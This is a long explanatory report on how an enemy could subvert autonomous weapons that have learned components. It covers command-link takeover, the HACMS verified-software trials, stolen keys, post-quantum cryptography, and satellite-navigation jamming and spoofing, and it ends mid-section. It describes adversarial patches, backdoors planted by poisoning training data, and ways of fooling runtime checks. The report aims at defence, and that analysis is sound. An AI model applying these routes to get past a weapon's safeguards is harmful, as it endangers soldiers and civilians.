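# Can learned autonomous weapons withstand hostile interference in combat?

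## What could an enemy make an autonomous weapon do, and by what routes?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition is close to the US Department of Defense's, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats as standard. It includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, if they can attack without waiting for that person. It does not require artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood point out that anti-radiation missiles, missile-interception systems and even landmines qualify, and some of these have existed for decades. In 2026, a United Nations expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, which adds that the weapon can identify its target and that the engagement can kill people.

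Newer autonomous weapons contain learned components, which are pieces of software whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data by machine learning instead of writing out rules. Militaries now test and use drones and ground vehicles that rely on these components to recognise targets and sometimes to choose actions. An enemy can try to divert these machines from their owner's purpose by attacking their software, their radio link, their sensors, the data they learned from or their means of recognising friendly forces.

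In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report to the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) warned that an enemy might capture and hack military robots and unleash them on American forces. They thought hacking was a near-term prospect, while robots that manufacture other robots were a distant one. An autonomous robot lacks a weak point of earlier weapons, a human operator whom the other side can strike. An enemy can also trap a ground robot and recover it whole, which seldom happens with a tank or an aircraft. Lin and colleagues saw that the obvious remedies create new problems. An enemy could trigger a kill switch designed to shut the robot off. A robot that defends itself against capture will open fire more readily, which weakens one of the main protections that robots might offer civilians, a readiness to hold fire.

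### Which parts are learned

In most designs, the learned part is perception. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a drone that the Swedish software company flew over snow at Karlskoga. A small neural network, YOLOv8 Nano, detects objects in each camera frame and gives each one a class (such as command vehicle or radar vehicle), a box marking its place in the image, and a confidence score. This takes about 30 milliseconds, in which a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 60 centimetres.

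Everything after that is ordinary software, as far as Scaleout describes it. The program calculates an object's distance from camera geometry and the known size of its class. If a vehicle of real height *H* appears *h* pixels tall through a lens with a focal length of *f* pixels, its distance is *f* × *H* / *h*. Single-frame estimates were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent. Averaging them over successive frames, with more weight on confident detections, brought the estimate within one to two metres of the target's true position. A scoring formula then ranks the targets. If the chosen target drops out of view, the drone flies to where the camera last saw it. Once the target reappears, the drone is steered in by a PID controller, a standard feedback formula that corrects the course using the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing.

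The recogniser's errors carry through these ordinary stages. Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels and the box is 30 pixels tall. For a vehicle class 3 metres high, the program computes a distance of 100 metres. If the recogniser has mistaken the vehicle for a type 4 metres high, the same correct arithmetic gives 133 metres, and the scoring formula then uses the wrong vehicle type and location. Averaging across frames cancels errors that vary randomly, but not an error that an enemy has arranged to appear in every frame.

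Some systems learn a policy, the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, as well as perception. TechSpot reported a closed test in California in which the startup Scout AI entered a command phrase into its system. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) planned the mission and assigned the work to models about a tenth that size on a ground vehicle and on drones, which sent their own commands to the driving and flight software. The system found its target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. An enemy can look for mistakes in how such a system chooses actions as well as in how it recognizes objects.

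The learned part of a weapon also changes over time. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, drones in Ukraine now recognise targets in combat at an average of 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, but the models need continual updates from the field because enemies refine their evasion. Scaleout has built a system for this, in which ground stations train on what their own units have seen, share the resulting changes to the model, and send new versions to whole swarms. Each update can fix a weakness, but it also gives an enemy another chance to corrupt the data or tamper with the delivery.

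### How far deployment has gone

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a report for *The New York Times*, set out the evidence that no pilot was flying it. Operators had programmed the drone to travel to that petrol station. Once it was close, the onboard software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. In the wreckage, investigators found no antennas, but they found a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its contents were unencrypted, so Ukrainian officials could see the terrain images the drone used to navigate and work out from the code which types of target it looked for. Kateryna Bondar,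 a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of system killing civilians.

Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, while Ukrainian officials and outside experts supplied the account of what the software did. The strike is good evidence that armies already use these weapons. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been deliberately aiming its experimental drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, so the strike is no evidence that an enemy can subvert them.

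A drone without antennas has no radio link for an enemy to enter, but Samuel Bendett of the Center for Naval Analyses noted in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that the data on board then become the sole basis for a strike decision. Some of the Russian drones failed to explode, which left Ukraine with intact examples. Nobody has reported reprogramming one, the outcome that worried Lin and colleagues, but Ukraine now knows what the recogniser is meant to detect. Digital Trends reported that Ukraine has run its own autonomous tests against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Ukraine's former defence minister said that these tests killed no civilians.

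The Swedish test came six months before the Zaporizhzhia strike and under far gentler conditions. In January 2026 a drone from BAE Systems Bofors, running Scaleout's software, found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the limits of the mission, one of them pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320. Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area and attacks radar transmitters, has picked targets on board since the 1990s. But the Harpy homes in on a radio emission, while the Swedish drone had to recognise a vehicle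 by its appearance.

A drone that can do without a radio link can still lose its satellite navigation, so TechRadar goes too far in suggesting that such a drone is essentially immune to jamming. Scaleout's test showed that the drone could finish its mission without relying on the link, but the link stayed up throughout, so the test did not show what happens when someone attacks it. Scaleout's account of the Karlskoga flight, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration, lists cold, fog and low contrast as difficulties, but not an opponent trying to fool the camera.

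### Outcomes and routes

This section compares the possibilities using an imaginary drone. It carries a camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, a radio link, a learned target recogniser, an identification friend or foe (IFF) interrogator and a warhead. IFF is an exchange of coded radio signals that can confirm a friend.

Before launch, the drone's operator sends it a search area and a list of target types over the command link, the radio channel that carries orders, mission data and software to the drone. The drone flies to the area by satellite navigation and searches with its camera. When the recogniser classifies an object as a tank with enough confidence, the IFF interrogator sends it a coded question. A valid reply stops the attack. A missing reply doesn't prove that the vehicle is hostile, because it may be civilian, or friendly with a broken radio. Combat identification, which means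 deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral, therefore needs more than IFF. If no reply comes and the object is on the list and inside the area, the drone attacks.

An enemy may want the drone to destroy itself, which only removes it. The enemy gains more if the drone attacks its own side. The enemy may also settle for a useless strike, such as one that uses up a warhead on a plywood decoy, or a strike that discredits the drone's owner by breaking international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict.

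| Route | The drone destroys itself | It attacks its own side | It attacks unlawfully or uselessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command link and software | A false order sends it into the ground | A false order moves the search area over friendly troops | A false order names a clinic or an empty field |
| False sensor signals | A false position leads it into a hillside | A false position makes friendly lines look like the search area | An altered object passes for a tank, or a tank for a lorry |
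| Exploitation of the policy | Enemy movements draw it into a crash or keep it circling until its battery dies | Enemy movements draw it towards friendly troops | Enemy movements draw it towards civilians or decoys |
| Corrupted training | A hidden signal sets off a fatal manoeuvre | A hidden signal makes friendly vehicles register as targets | The recogniser overlooks real tanks or picks out civilian lorries |
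| Confusion about who is friendly | No direct way, though its own side may shoot it down | A friend's IFF reply never arrives | An enemy passes as a friend, and the drone spends its warhead elsewhere |

The table covers what is possible in principle, but the routes differ greatly in what an enemy must do. An enemy using the command link must reach the drone by radio and get it to accept a message, which isn't necessary when interfering with sensors. Jamming drowns out a signal, which mostly takes information away from the drone. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one that looks real, and can lead the drone somewhere. An enemy can also fool the camera with an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a learned component gives a wrong output. A printed, physical adversarial example is called an adversarial patch.

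Exploiting the policy may involve no false signal. The camera correctly shows the enemy driving, hiding or manoeuvring, but the enemy has found behaviour to which the policy responds badly. The example drone chooses its actions by written rules, so this route applies fully only to a version with a learned policy. Corrupting the training requires access long before the battle. Data poisoning means corrupting the data from which a model learns. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present.

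### Takeover and deception

If the example drone dives on a friendly column, people might call the cause hacking whether it was a takeover or a deception, though the two have little in common. In a takeover, someone other than the owner has given the orders. The software may be in perfect condition, with the drone having accepted a message that gave it a new search area and flown there. In a deception, only the owner commanded the drone, and its software ran as built but on false information, perhaps a shifted position or a recogniser's report of an enemy tank where a friendly one stood.

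The defences worth buying depend on whether the owner fears a takeover or a deception. Against a takeover, authentication checks that a message comes from the holder of a given key and that nobody has altered it. Authorisation checks that the sender has permission to give that particular command, so that someone with a stolen maintenance key, for example, cannot order an attack. Formally verified flight software, which has a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, can close off further ways in. None of these stops a deception through the camera, because authentication cannot check the light from a painted lorry, and a proof that the flight software correctly carries out the recogniser's output still holds when that output is wrong. Protection against deception requires something like a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a system's outputs during operation and can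 overrule them. It also requires a sensible fallback behaviour for when the system loses its link or its inputs seem unreliable. Better recognition does not prevent a takeover, and would make a captured drone more accurate in finding the column that the enemy had told it to attack.

A red team, a group with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses, has to try both routes. An inquiry after the event has to consider both too, because the damage looks the same, and it also has to consider that there may have been no enemy at all. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army killed nine friendly soldiers and wounded 14, in what Lin and colleagues record as a malfunction.

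Corrupted training fits neither description well. The enemy sends no command, and when the trigger appears, the camera shows it accurately. The recogniser runs just as its owner installed it. It may carry the owner's valid signature, because the owner trained and signed it without knowing that the enemy had corrupted the training data.

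## Can an enemy take control through the command link or a software upload?

June Andronick, a computer scientist at the Australian research institute NICTA, demonstrated a simple takeover with two quadcopters and a hostile ground station made of laptops. VICE's *the open source code that defends drones from hackers* reports that when the station tried to hack both, an ordinary commercial drone fell to the ground. The other, which carried protective software, flashed its lights to alert its pilot, moved out of the way and kept flying. The hostile station had sent a command to stop the flight software. Paganini (2014), in *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow*, quotes Andronick as saying that the commercial drone "will accept the command, kill the software and just drop from the sky".

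This attack worked because the drone obeyed a stop command without checking that the sender was authorised to give it. An enemy can also send a malformed message, which may trigger a bug in the receiving software and make the drone run instructions hidden in the message, or send a false update that the drone may install. Engineers can defend all of these routes well, and a US programme tested much of that defence on a full-sized helicopter, but the defence stops helping once the enemy has a valid key.

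### From radio message to action

Suppose the operator of the imaginary drone described earlier orders it to move its search area. The radio delivers a string of bytes, which software called a parser turns into a sender, a command type and coordinates. If the parser is badly written, an over-long field can overwrite neighbouring memory, and in the worst case the drone then runs code the enemy chose. The enemy doesn't need a key, because the drone must parse some of the message to find the part that proves who sent it. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, roughly 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the main public catalogue relate to parsing.

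In a common design for authenticating commands, the operator and the drone share a secret key *K*. The operator's equipment computes a short tag, *t* = MAC(*K*, *n* ‖ *m*), where *m* is the command, *n* is a counter, ‖ joins the two together, and MAC is a message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. The drone computes the tag again from what it received and compares the two tags. An enemy who guesses a 128-bit tag has one chance in 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, of being right on each attempt, assuming that the function is sound and *K* is still secret.

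The counter prevents replay. An enemy can record a genuine order along with its tag and transmit both again later, without being able to read either. Without the counter, yesterday's order to search a valley would still authenticate today, after friendly troops have moved in. The drone therefore stores the highest *n* it has accepted and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. The enemy cannot raise the number on a recorded message without invalidating the tag, which covers it. The drone has to keep the stored *n* through a restart, or old orders become valid again whenever it reboots.

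The aircraft must separately check what each ground station is authorised to do, because STANAG 4586, a NATO protocol, lets any compliant station control any compliant unmanned aircraft. One station might have permission to point the camera and another to set the route. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues modelled these levels of authority for a Boeing helicopter, using a tool that either proves a property of the design or produces a scenario in which the property fails. They verified that the helicopter would not act on a message from a station whose level was too low, and that it would grant a level only if its current state and the permissions set before the mission both allowed it.

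The drone should carry out the order only after it passes these checks. The checks do little good if a message can bypass them and reach the flight controls, so Cofer and colleagues also used a tool to trace every path a message could take through the software between decryption and execution.

### Updates and learned models

An enemy who can replace the drone's software can control it without forging individual orders. The usual protection is a digital signature. The manufacturer computes a hash of the new file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a private key. The drone holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. It recomputes the hash and installs the file only if the signature is valid for that hash. The signature should also cover a version number, so that the drone can reject a genuine old release that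 an enemy sends to exploit a known flaw.

Secure boot repeats the check every time the drone starts. A small program in permanent memory checks the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the flight software. Nothing checks the first program, which engineers call the hardware root of trust, so they make it hard to change.

When a weapon has a learned component, the signature has to cover data files as well as programs. A recogniser's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, also called weights, which are stored in a data file. A drone that verified only its programs would load altered weights without detecting the change. The list of target types and the confidence threshold need the same protection, because lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 changes what the drone attacks without changing its code.

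Frequent retraining, as in Scaleout's system, makes the signing key harder to protect. A unit that wants a new model the same night cannot wait for someone to sign it with a key kept in a vault in another country. Faster updates therefore mean keeping the key closer to the front and letting more people use it.

### The HACMS experiment

The best test of these defences on real aircraft is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Kathleen Fisher, who managed the programme, writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that it ran in three 18-month phases and used two aircraft. Researchers developed their methods on a hobby quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot, 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

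At the start, a red team of professional penetration testers attacked both aircraft, with access to the documentation, source code and design meetings. Cofer and colleagues report that the quadcopter was trivial to compromise, in one case because its radio traffic was unencrypted. The team broke into the helicopter in less than an hour through configuration and memory flaws involving third-party components. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. The red team moved easily from the helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground, to the computer that flies it.

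The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. For the flight-control functions they used Ivory, a language they had designed to rule out common errors. Ivory fixes the length of every array and forbids arithmetic on memory addresses, which prevents an over-long input field from overwriting adjacent memory, as it can with a careless parser. Other tools used a model of the design to generate the code that connects the components, which left fewer places where the finished software could differ from the design.

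They put seL4, the kernel that Andronick's group had developed, underneath the mission computer's software. A kernel controls every program's access to memory and to other programs. seL4 does little else, and it is small enough that its developers could prove, with a computer checking each step, that the running binary matches its specification and that the specification enforces isolation. If the designers have declared no channel from partition A to partition B, a program in A cannot change anything in B. Klein, Andronick and colleagues build the security of whole systems on that guarantee in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. In HACMS, one partition held the security-critical code, including the links to the ground station and the flight computer, and another held the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux.

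The red team could not break into the rebuilt quadcopter. DARPA then gave the team six weeks with the rebuilt Little Bird helicopter, and it failed again. For the next round the team started inside the camera partition, where, Fisher notes, it could run its own code with full administrator rights, but it could not get out of the partition. The programme finally repeated the attack in flight with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

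Two more in-flight attacks came closer to a hostile program. In one, an infected maintenance device in the helicopter's USB socket tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, camera software that a supplier had supposedly tampered with tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The final version of the helicopter's software stopped both attacks.

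These are strong results, partly because the attackers knew the design so well, but accounts of them differ. DARPA writes that the intruders were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. Cofer and colleagues report only that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered portions, and the red team itself wrote that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack". The helicopter's flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. The development team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified. The guarantee also assumes that the processor behaves as documented.

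DARPA later invited anyone at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, to attack the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. In a video shown there, hackers entered an unprotected quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its camera software, overwrote the encryption keys for its command link, and flew it back to their own base. They never had to break the encryption. On the HACMS version, hackers could control the camera but could not reach the keys from it.

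Existing drones may benefit without a complete software rewrite. In what Fisher calls a "cyber-retrofit", engineers rebuild the critical parts and isolate the remaining old code in a partition. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a version for older drones that use MAVLink, a popular drone messaging protocol. This version adds runtime monitors to seL4's isolation.

### Two assumptions

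Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes or destroys the aircraft. They thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft. They add that if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

If Andronick's laptops had held an authorised user's credentials, the HACMS aircraft would also have treated the order to stop the flight software as legitimate. The HACMS researchers proved that the aircraft acts on authenticated messages that it receives. An owner needs that guarantee for a recall order, but it also means that the aircraft would obey a false order from someone with stolen credentials. None of the checks considers whether an order is lawful, and the thief could also send a self-destruct command.

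The HACMS requirements assume that nobody can prevent jamming, or stop an enemy from flooding the receiver with well-formed messages that fail authorisation but still take time to reject. They therefore do not guarantee secure control. The aircraft must reject unauthorised commands under all conditions, but it is required to carry out authorised ones promptly only when nobody is attacking the link. If the link fails, the aircraft must switch to a preset fallback behaviour.

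A remotely piloted aircraft that loses its link usually fails its mission, but an autonomous weapon may go on to attack. An enemy who cannot forge orders can still block the owner's order to call off a strike, and the software proof does not prevent that.

### A learned component inside a partition

The camera partition on the HACMS quadcopter ran a simple object detector that found objects of a chosen colour, drew boxes around them and sent the video to the ground. The designers were able to class this software as untrusted because nothing in the flight controls depended on its output.

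An autonomous weapon chooses what to attack using the recogniser's boxes, so its designers have to declare a channel from the camera partition to the software that selects a target and steers. seL4 protects that channel whether or not the boxes are correct, so the most impressive HACMS result carries over only in part. An intruder in the camera partition of the imaginary drone could not reach its keys or rewrite its flight code, but could report a friendly lorry as an enemy tank with a confidence of 0.97. A check at the boundary can reject a box outside the image or a target outside the search area, but it cannot identify a false report that is in the correct format and within those limits.

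Even without an intruder, engineers cannot prove that a recogniser identifies targets correctly. A proof shows that software meets a specification. Isolation can be specified exactly, for example by stating that one partition cannot write to another's memory. A specification for a recogniser would have to define which of all possible arrays of pixel values show a tank, and engineers train recognisers because they cannot write that definition down. They can prove that the program multiplies the weights correctly and never corrupts memory, and that its output stays the same when the pixels of a given image change by less than some small amount. But the recogniser may have mislabelled the original image, and a net or a coat of paint on a real vehicle changes the pixels by far more. An isolation proof doesn't address these problems because it covers only where information can flow, not whether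 the information is true.

### Stolen keys, insiders and suppliers

If a drone comes down without exploding, as some of Russia's experimental ones did, the enemy may recover its keys. In the shared-key design described above, the same key both checks and makes tags. If a whole fleet uses the same key, the enemy could use one recovered drone to command every drone still flying.

Owners can limit the damage from a captured drone by giving each drone its own key, stored in a chip that erases itself when someone opens it. They can also sign commands with a private key kept at the ground station. A captured drone then gives the enemy only the public key, which can't be used to forge commands, but the ground station becomes a target for theft. Cancelling a stolen key is difficult because the cancellation has to travel over a link that the enemy may be jamming. Keys that expire at the end of each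 mission avoid this problem, but owners have to load new ones every time.

Authorisation helps against an insider whose permissions are limited. For example, a camera operator who changes sides cannot move the search area. The remedy for a commander with full permissions is to require signatures from two people for a new search area or a new model. That would relax the HACMS assumption that any one authorised user can order anything. It also slows the owner down in a fight, and the second person may be out of contact.

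The supply-chain attack on the Little Bird started in the camera software, which the designers already distrusted and had isolated in its own partition. If a supplier's code ran in the trusted partition, that isolation would not contain an attack from it. The seL4 proof covers the kernel's binary, so a tampered compiler could not change the kernel unnoticed. There is less protection below the kernel, because the whole proof assumes that the processor works correctly, and a tampered processor would break that assumption. A supplier who holds the signing key can make the drone install any software.

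### Cryptography that ages

All of these checks depend on nobody being able to forge a tag or a signature without the key. Governments have planned for years for the possibility that this will change. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that a powerful enough quantum computer could "thwart existing authentication protocols" as well as decrypt secrets. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

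On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to those standards. Officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The technology chief of Britain's cyber security agency called the discovery "valid" and confirmed that it concerns algorithms now in use (CNA, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*).

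The NSA's call covers military command links without naming them, because national security systems include military command and control and weapons equipment, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains. The companies' statement does not name these links either. The Department of War's *Securing Global Dominance*, which announces the department's own migration strategy, explicitly includes command and control systems. None of this is evidence that an enemy can now forge orders to a drone.

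A drone's exposure depends on which cryptographic algorithms it uses. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures and for agreeing on keys, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda acknowledges that the advisory doesn't say this outright. If this inference is right, a drone that checks its updates with such a signature has a serious problem. A command link that uses only shared keys, loaded by hand before launch, doesn't depend on elliptic curves.

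Valsorda also argues that authentication, which engineers had put off while they protected secrets, has become urgent. They put it off because an enemy can record an encrypted message today and read it in ten years, whereas a signature forged in ten years cannot alter an order that a drone carried out today. That reasoning fails for long-lived equipment, because a vehicle bought in 2026 with an old signature check fixed in its permanent memory will still trust that check in 2040. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NSA singles out this problem, warning that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase, so that owners would have to replace the hardware. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial equipment for national security systems must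 support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027 and that older systems that cannot run them face removal by 2030. The War Department wants its high-impact systems converted by 2030 and the broader force by 2031.

For signing software and firmware in US national security systems, Stern (2026) lists algorithms including LMS and XMSS, which rely only on the strength of a hash function. Each key can make only a fixed number of signatures, and the signer must never use the same part of the key twice, or an enemy may be able to forge a signature. An organisation that signs a few releases a year can manage this easily, but LMS and XMSS are less suitable for several field stations signing new models every night. Those stations would do better with ML-DSA, the list's general-purpose signature algorithm.

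New algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, though no production system was affected. Because of this risk, the NSA also asks for equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to change algorithms later. The owner has to make the change before an enemy can forge the old signature, because the drone uses the old algorithm to check the update that installs the new one. An enemy who can forge that signature can send the drone an update as well.

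### Does verified software still cost too much?

Computer scientists first proposed using formal methods to assure software in 1973, and for decades most engineers considered them too expensive and laborious. Paganini gives an estimate of $60 million for the HACMS programme, and Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* puts the aircraft team's share at $18 million over four and a half years. That money also paid for inventing the tools, which are now free to use. An owner pays for software once per design, so $18 million works out to $1.8 million each for ten helicopters, or $180 each for 100,000 small drones.

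For small drones, keeping proofs valid is the bigger burden because their makers constantly change the software, and each change can invalidate part of a proof. DARPA lists the required expertise, training and upfront effort as drawbacks of formal methods, and its PROVERS programme aims to reduce the work of repairing proofs.

AI weakens this part of the objection most. It can now do much of the rewriting and produce long machine-checked proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a small, separate program checks every step of a proof. In principle, an owner could have AI repair the proof overnight after each change to the code. AI does not lower the cost of flight tests, red teams or secure hardware.

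Deciding what to prove also takes work. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about AI-found attacks, points out that machine-checked proofs depend heavily on how the theorem is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. Suppose an AI proves that a drone never carries out a command without a valid tag. This sounds like the theorem an owner would want, and the proof may be flawless, but the theorem also holds for a drone that has no counter to detect repeated commands. An enemy could record yesterday's order to search a valley and replay it today, and the drone would obey even if its own side's troops were now there.

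## Can it detect false navigation signals?

The imaginary drone's search area is a list of coordinates. The drone stays inside the area by comparing those coordinates with its own position, which it gets mainly from satellites. If an enemy makes that position wrong by 600 metres, the drone can follow its authenticated orders exactly and still search ground 600 metres outside the area, where there may be a village or its own side's trenches. The rule against attacking targets outside the area doesn't help, because the software works out a target's coordinates from the drone's own.

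A drone can detect a sudden false jump in its reported position within a second. A false position that drifts slowly away from the true one is much harder to detect. The available checks limit how far this drift can carry the drone off course, but they don't fully prevent it.

### How jamming and spoofing work

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its orbit. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and converts this into a distance, ρ = |*s* − *x*| + *cb*, where *s* is the satellite's position, *x* the receiver's, *c* the speed of light and *b* the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Shifting the arrival time by one microsecond changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

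Satellite navigation signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are very faint when they arrive, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out. Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa* describes how Russian transmitters jam a Ukrainian drone's receiver and then, while it searches for a signal, send a false one stronger than any other. If the false signal places the drone too far east, the autopilot flies west to correct the apparent error. Mediafax also cites a *Telegraph* report in which Ramsey Faragher, head of the Royal Institute of Navigation, says that Russia sends false dates, years or decades out, which can crash a drone's software.

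### Confirmed and disputed cases

The clearest demonstration took place at White Sands Missile Range in June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their University of Texas team, on a hilltop 620 metres away, took over an unmodified commercial drone hovering at 60 feet. Their signal gave the drone a false upward speed, and the autopilot compensated by diving. The attack worked even though the drone took its height from an altimeter, not GPS, because its software still used GPS vertical speed. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control.

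Shepard and colleagues found it easy to make a drone crash with false navigation signals but hard to steer it to a chosen place. They needed a specialised transmitter that could closely match the real signals. Precise steering would also have required knowing the drone's true position to within metres at every moment.

Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011 is a much weaker case. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an anonymous engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's command link, forcing it onto autopilot, and then used false GPS coordinates to make it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. The US military blamed a malfunction, according to Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane*. Shepard and colleagues call the claim highly questionable, because the drone should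 have been using encrypted military signals. They also mention a conjecture that would answer this objection, in which Iran jammed the military signals and the drone fell back on civil ones.

The war in Ukraine has produced many more cases. Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a stray Ukrainian drone hit an oil depot in Latvia, and a NATO fighter shot down another drone over Estonia. Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters that month, up from three at the start of 2025, and outside researchers traced interference to two coastal sites in Kaliningrad. Russia denies steering the drones. There is good evidence that Russian signals threw them off course, but it doesn't show that anyone chose the oil depot as a target. Steering a drone there would have required the kind of close tracking that the Texas team needed.

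Ukraine defends Kyiv with the Lima system, which makes receivers give their location as Peru. TechRadar's *No bullets, no interceptors* reports that the manufacturer says Lima diverted more than 10,000 Russian drones in the first three months of 2026, but that *The New York Times* could not confirm the figure. Mint's *The silent electronic battleground shaping the future of warfare* notes that it can be hard to tell whether interference or an ordinary failure brought a weapon down, and that Lima sometimes disrupts Ukraine's own drones. Military experts cited in HotNews' *Cum au ajuns rachetele rusești să confunde Kievul cu Lima* give a lower estimate. They think electronic warfare diverted about 40 per cent of the drones attacking Kyiv in early autumn.

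A false signal that shifts a weapon's apparent position 12,000 kilometres to Peru should be the easiest kind to detect. The attack can still work, because a weapon that rejects the signal has still lost its satellite navigation.

### Checks on the signal

Cryptography can authenticate a satellite signal, as it can a command. The satellite operator can sign the navigation data, as Europe's Galileo system began doing for civil users in 2025, or build an unpredictable code into the part of the signal that the receiver uses for timing. A signature proves who composed the message, but the receiver calculates its position from when the message arrives. An enemy who rebroadcasts genuine signals with altered delays can therefore shift that position without forging anything. This is another replay attack, but a message counter can't detect a delay of a few millionths of a second. An unpredictable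 timing code makes the attack harder, because the enemy can't generate the code in advance and has to relay it live, but neither method prevents jamming.

A receiver can also check for suspiciously strong signals. Shepard and colleagues point out that this catches an enemy who jams and spoofs at once, but usually misses a counterfeit signal only slightly stronger than the real one. In that case, the two signals overlap and distort each other. The receiver can check for this distortion too, but reflections from buildings and terrain cause similar distortions.

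A signal's direction is better evidence, because real satellites are scattered over the sky while all counterfeits from a single transmitter arrive from the same place. A controlled-reception-pattern antenna combines several elements and can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of the interference. Defense News reports that Ukraine's newer long-range drones carry such antennas, and Faragher expects them to defeat Russian interference eventually if their price keeps falling.

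An enemy can respond by using one transmitter per satellite, each placed roughly where that satellite appears in the sky. This attack, GNSS-WASP, can shift a whole swarm while nearly preserving the distances between its drones, so the drones cannot detect it by comparing positions. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, found that the curvature of the transmitters' waves can still reveal the attack. The attacker can delay the whole signal but cannot remove this curvature. A slightly curved wave from a source at distance *d* reaches a drone *q* metres from the swarm's centre later than a flat wave would, by the time light takes to travel *q*²/2*d*. That distance is 20 centimetres for a drone 45 metres out and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, but less than a millimetre for a real satellite.

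In simulations with 16 drones, the test detected the attack in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second windows during straight flight. It detected the attack in every window when the swarm turned in formation and its receivers measured frequency shifts precisely. The countermeasure proposed with GNSS-WASP detected at most 5 per cent. An attacker can still avoid detection by moving the transmitters farther away, but doubling the swarm's width quadruples the distance required. The method does not help a lone drone.

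### Comparing each reading with a prediction

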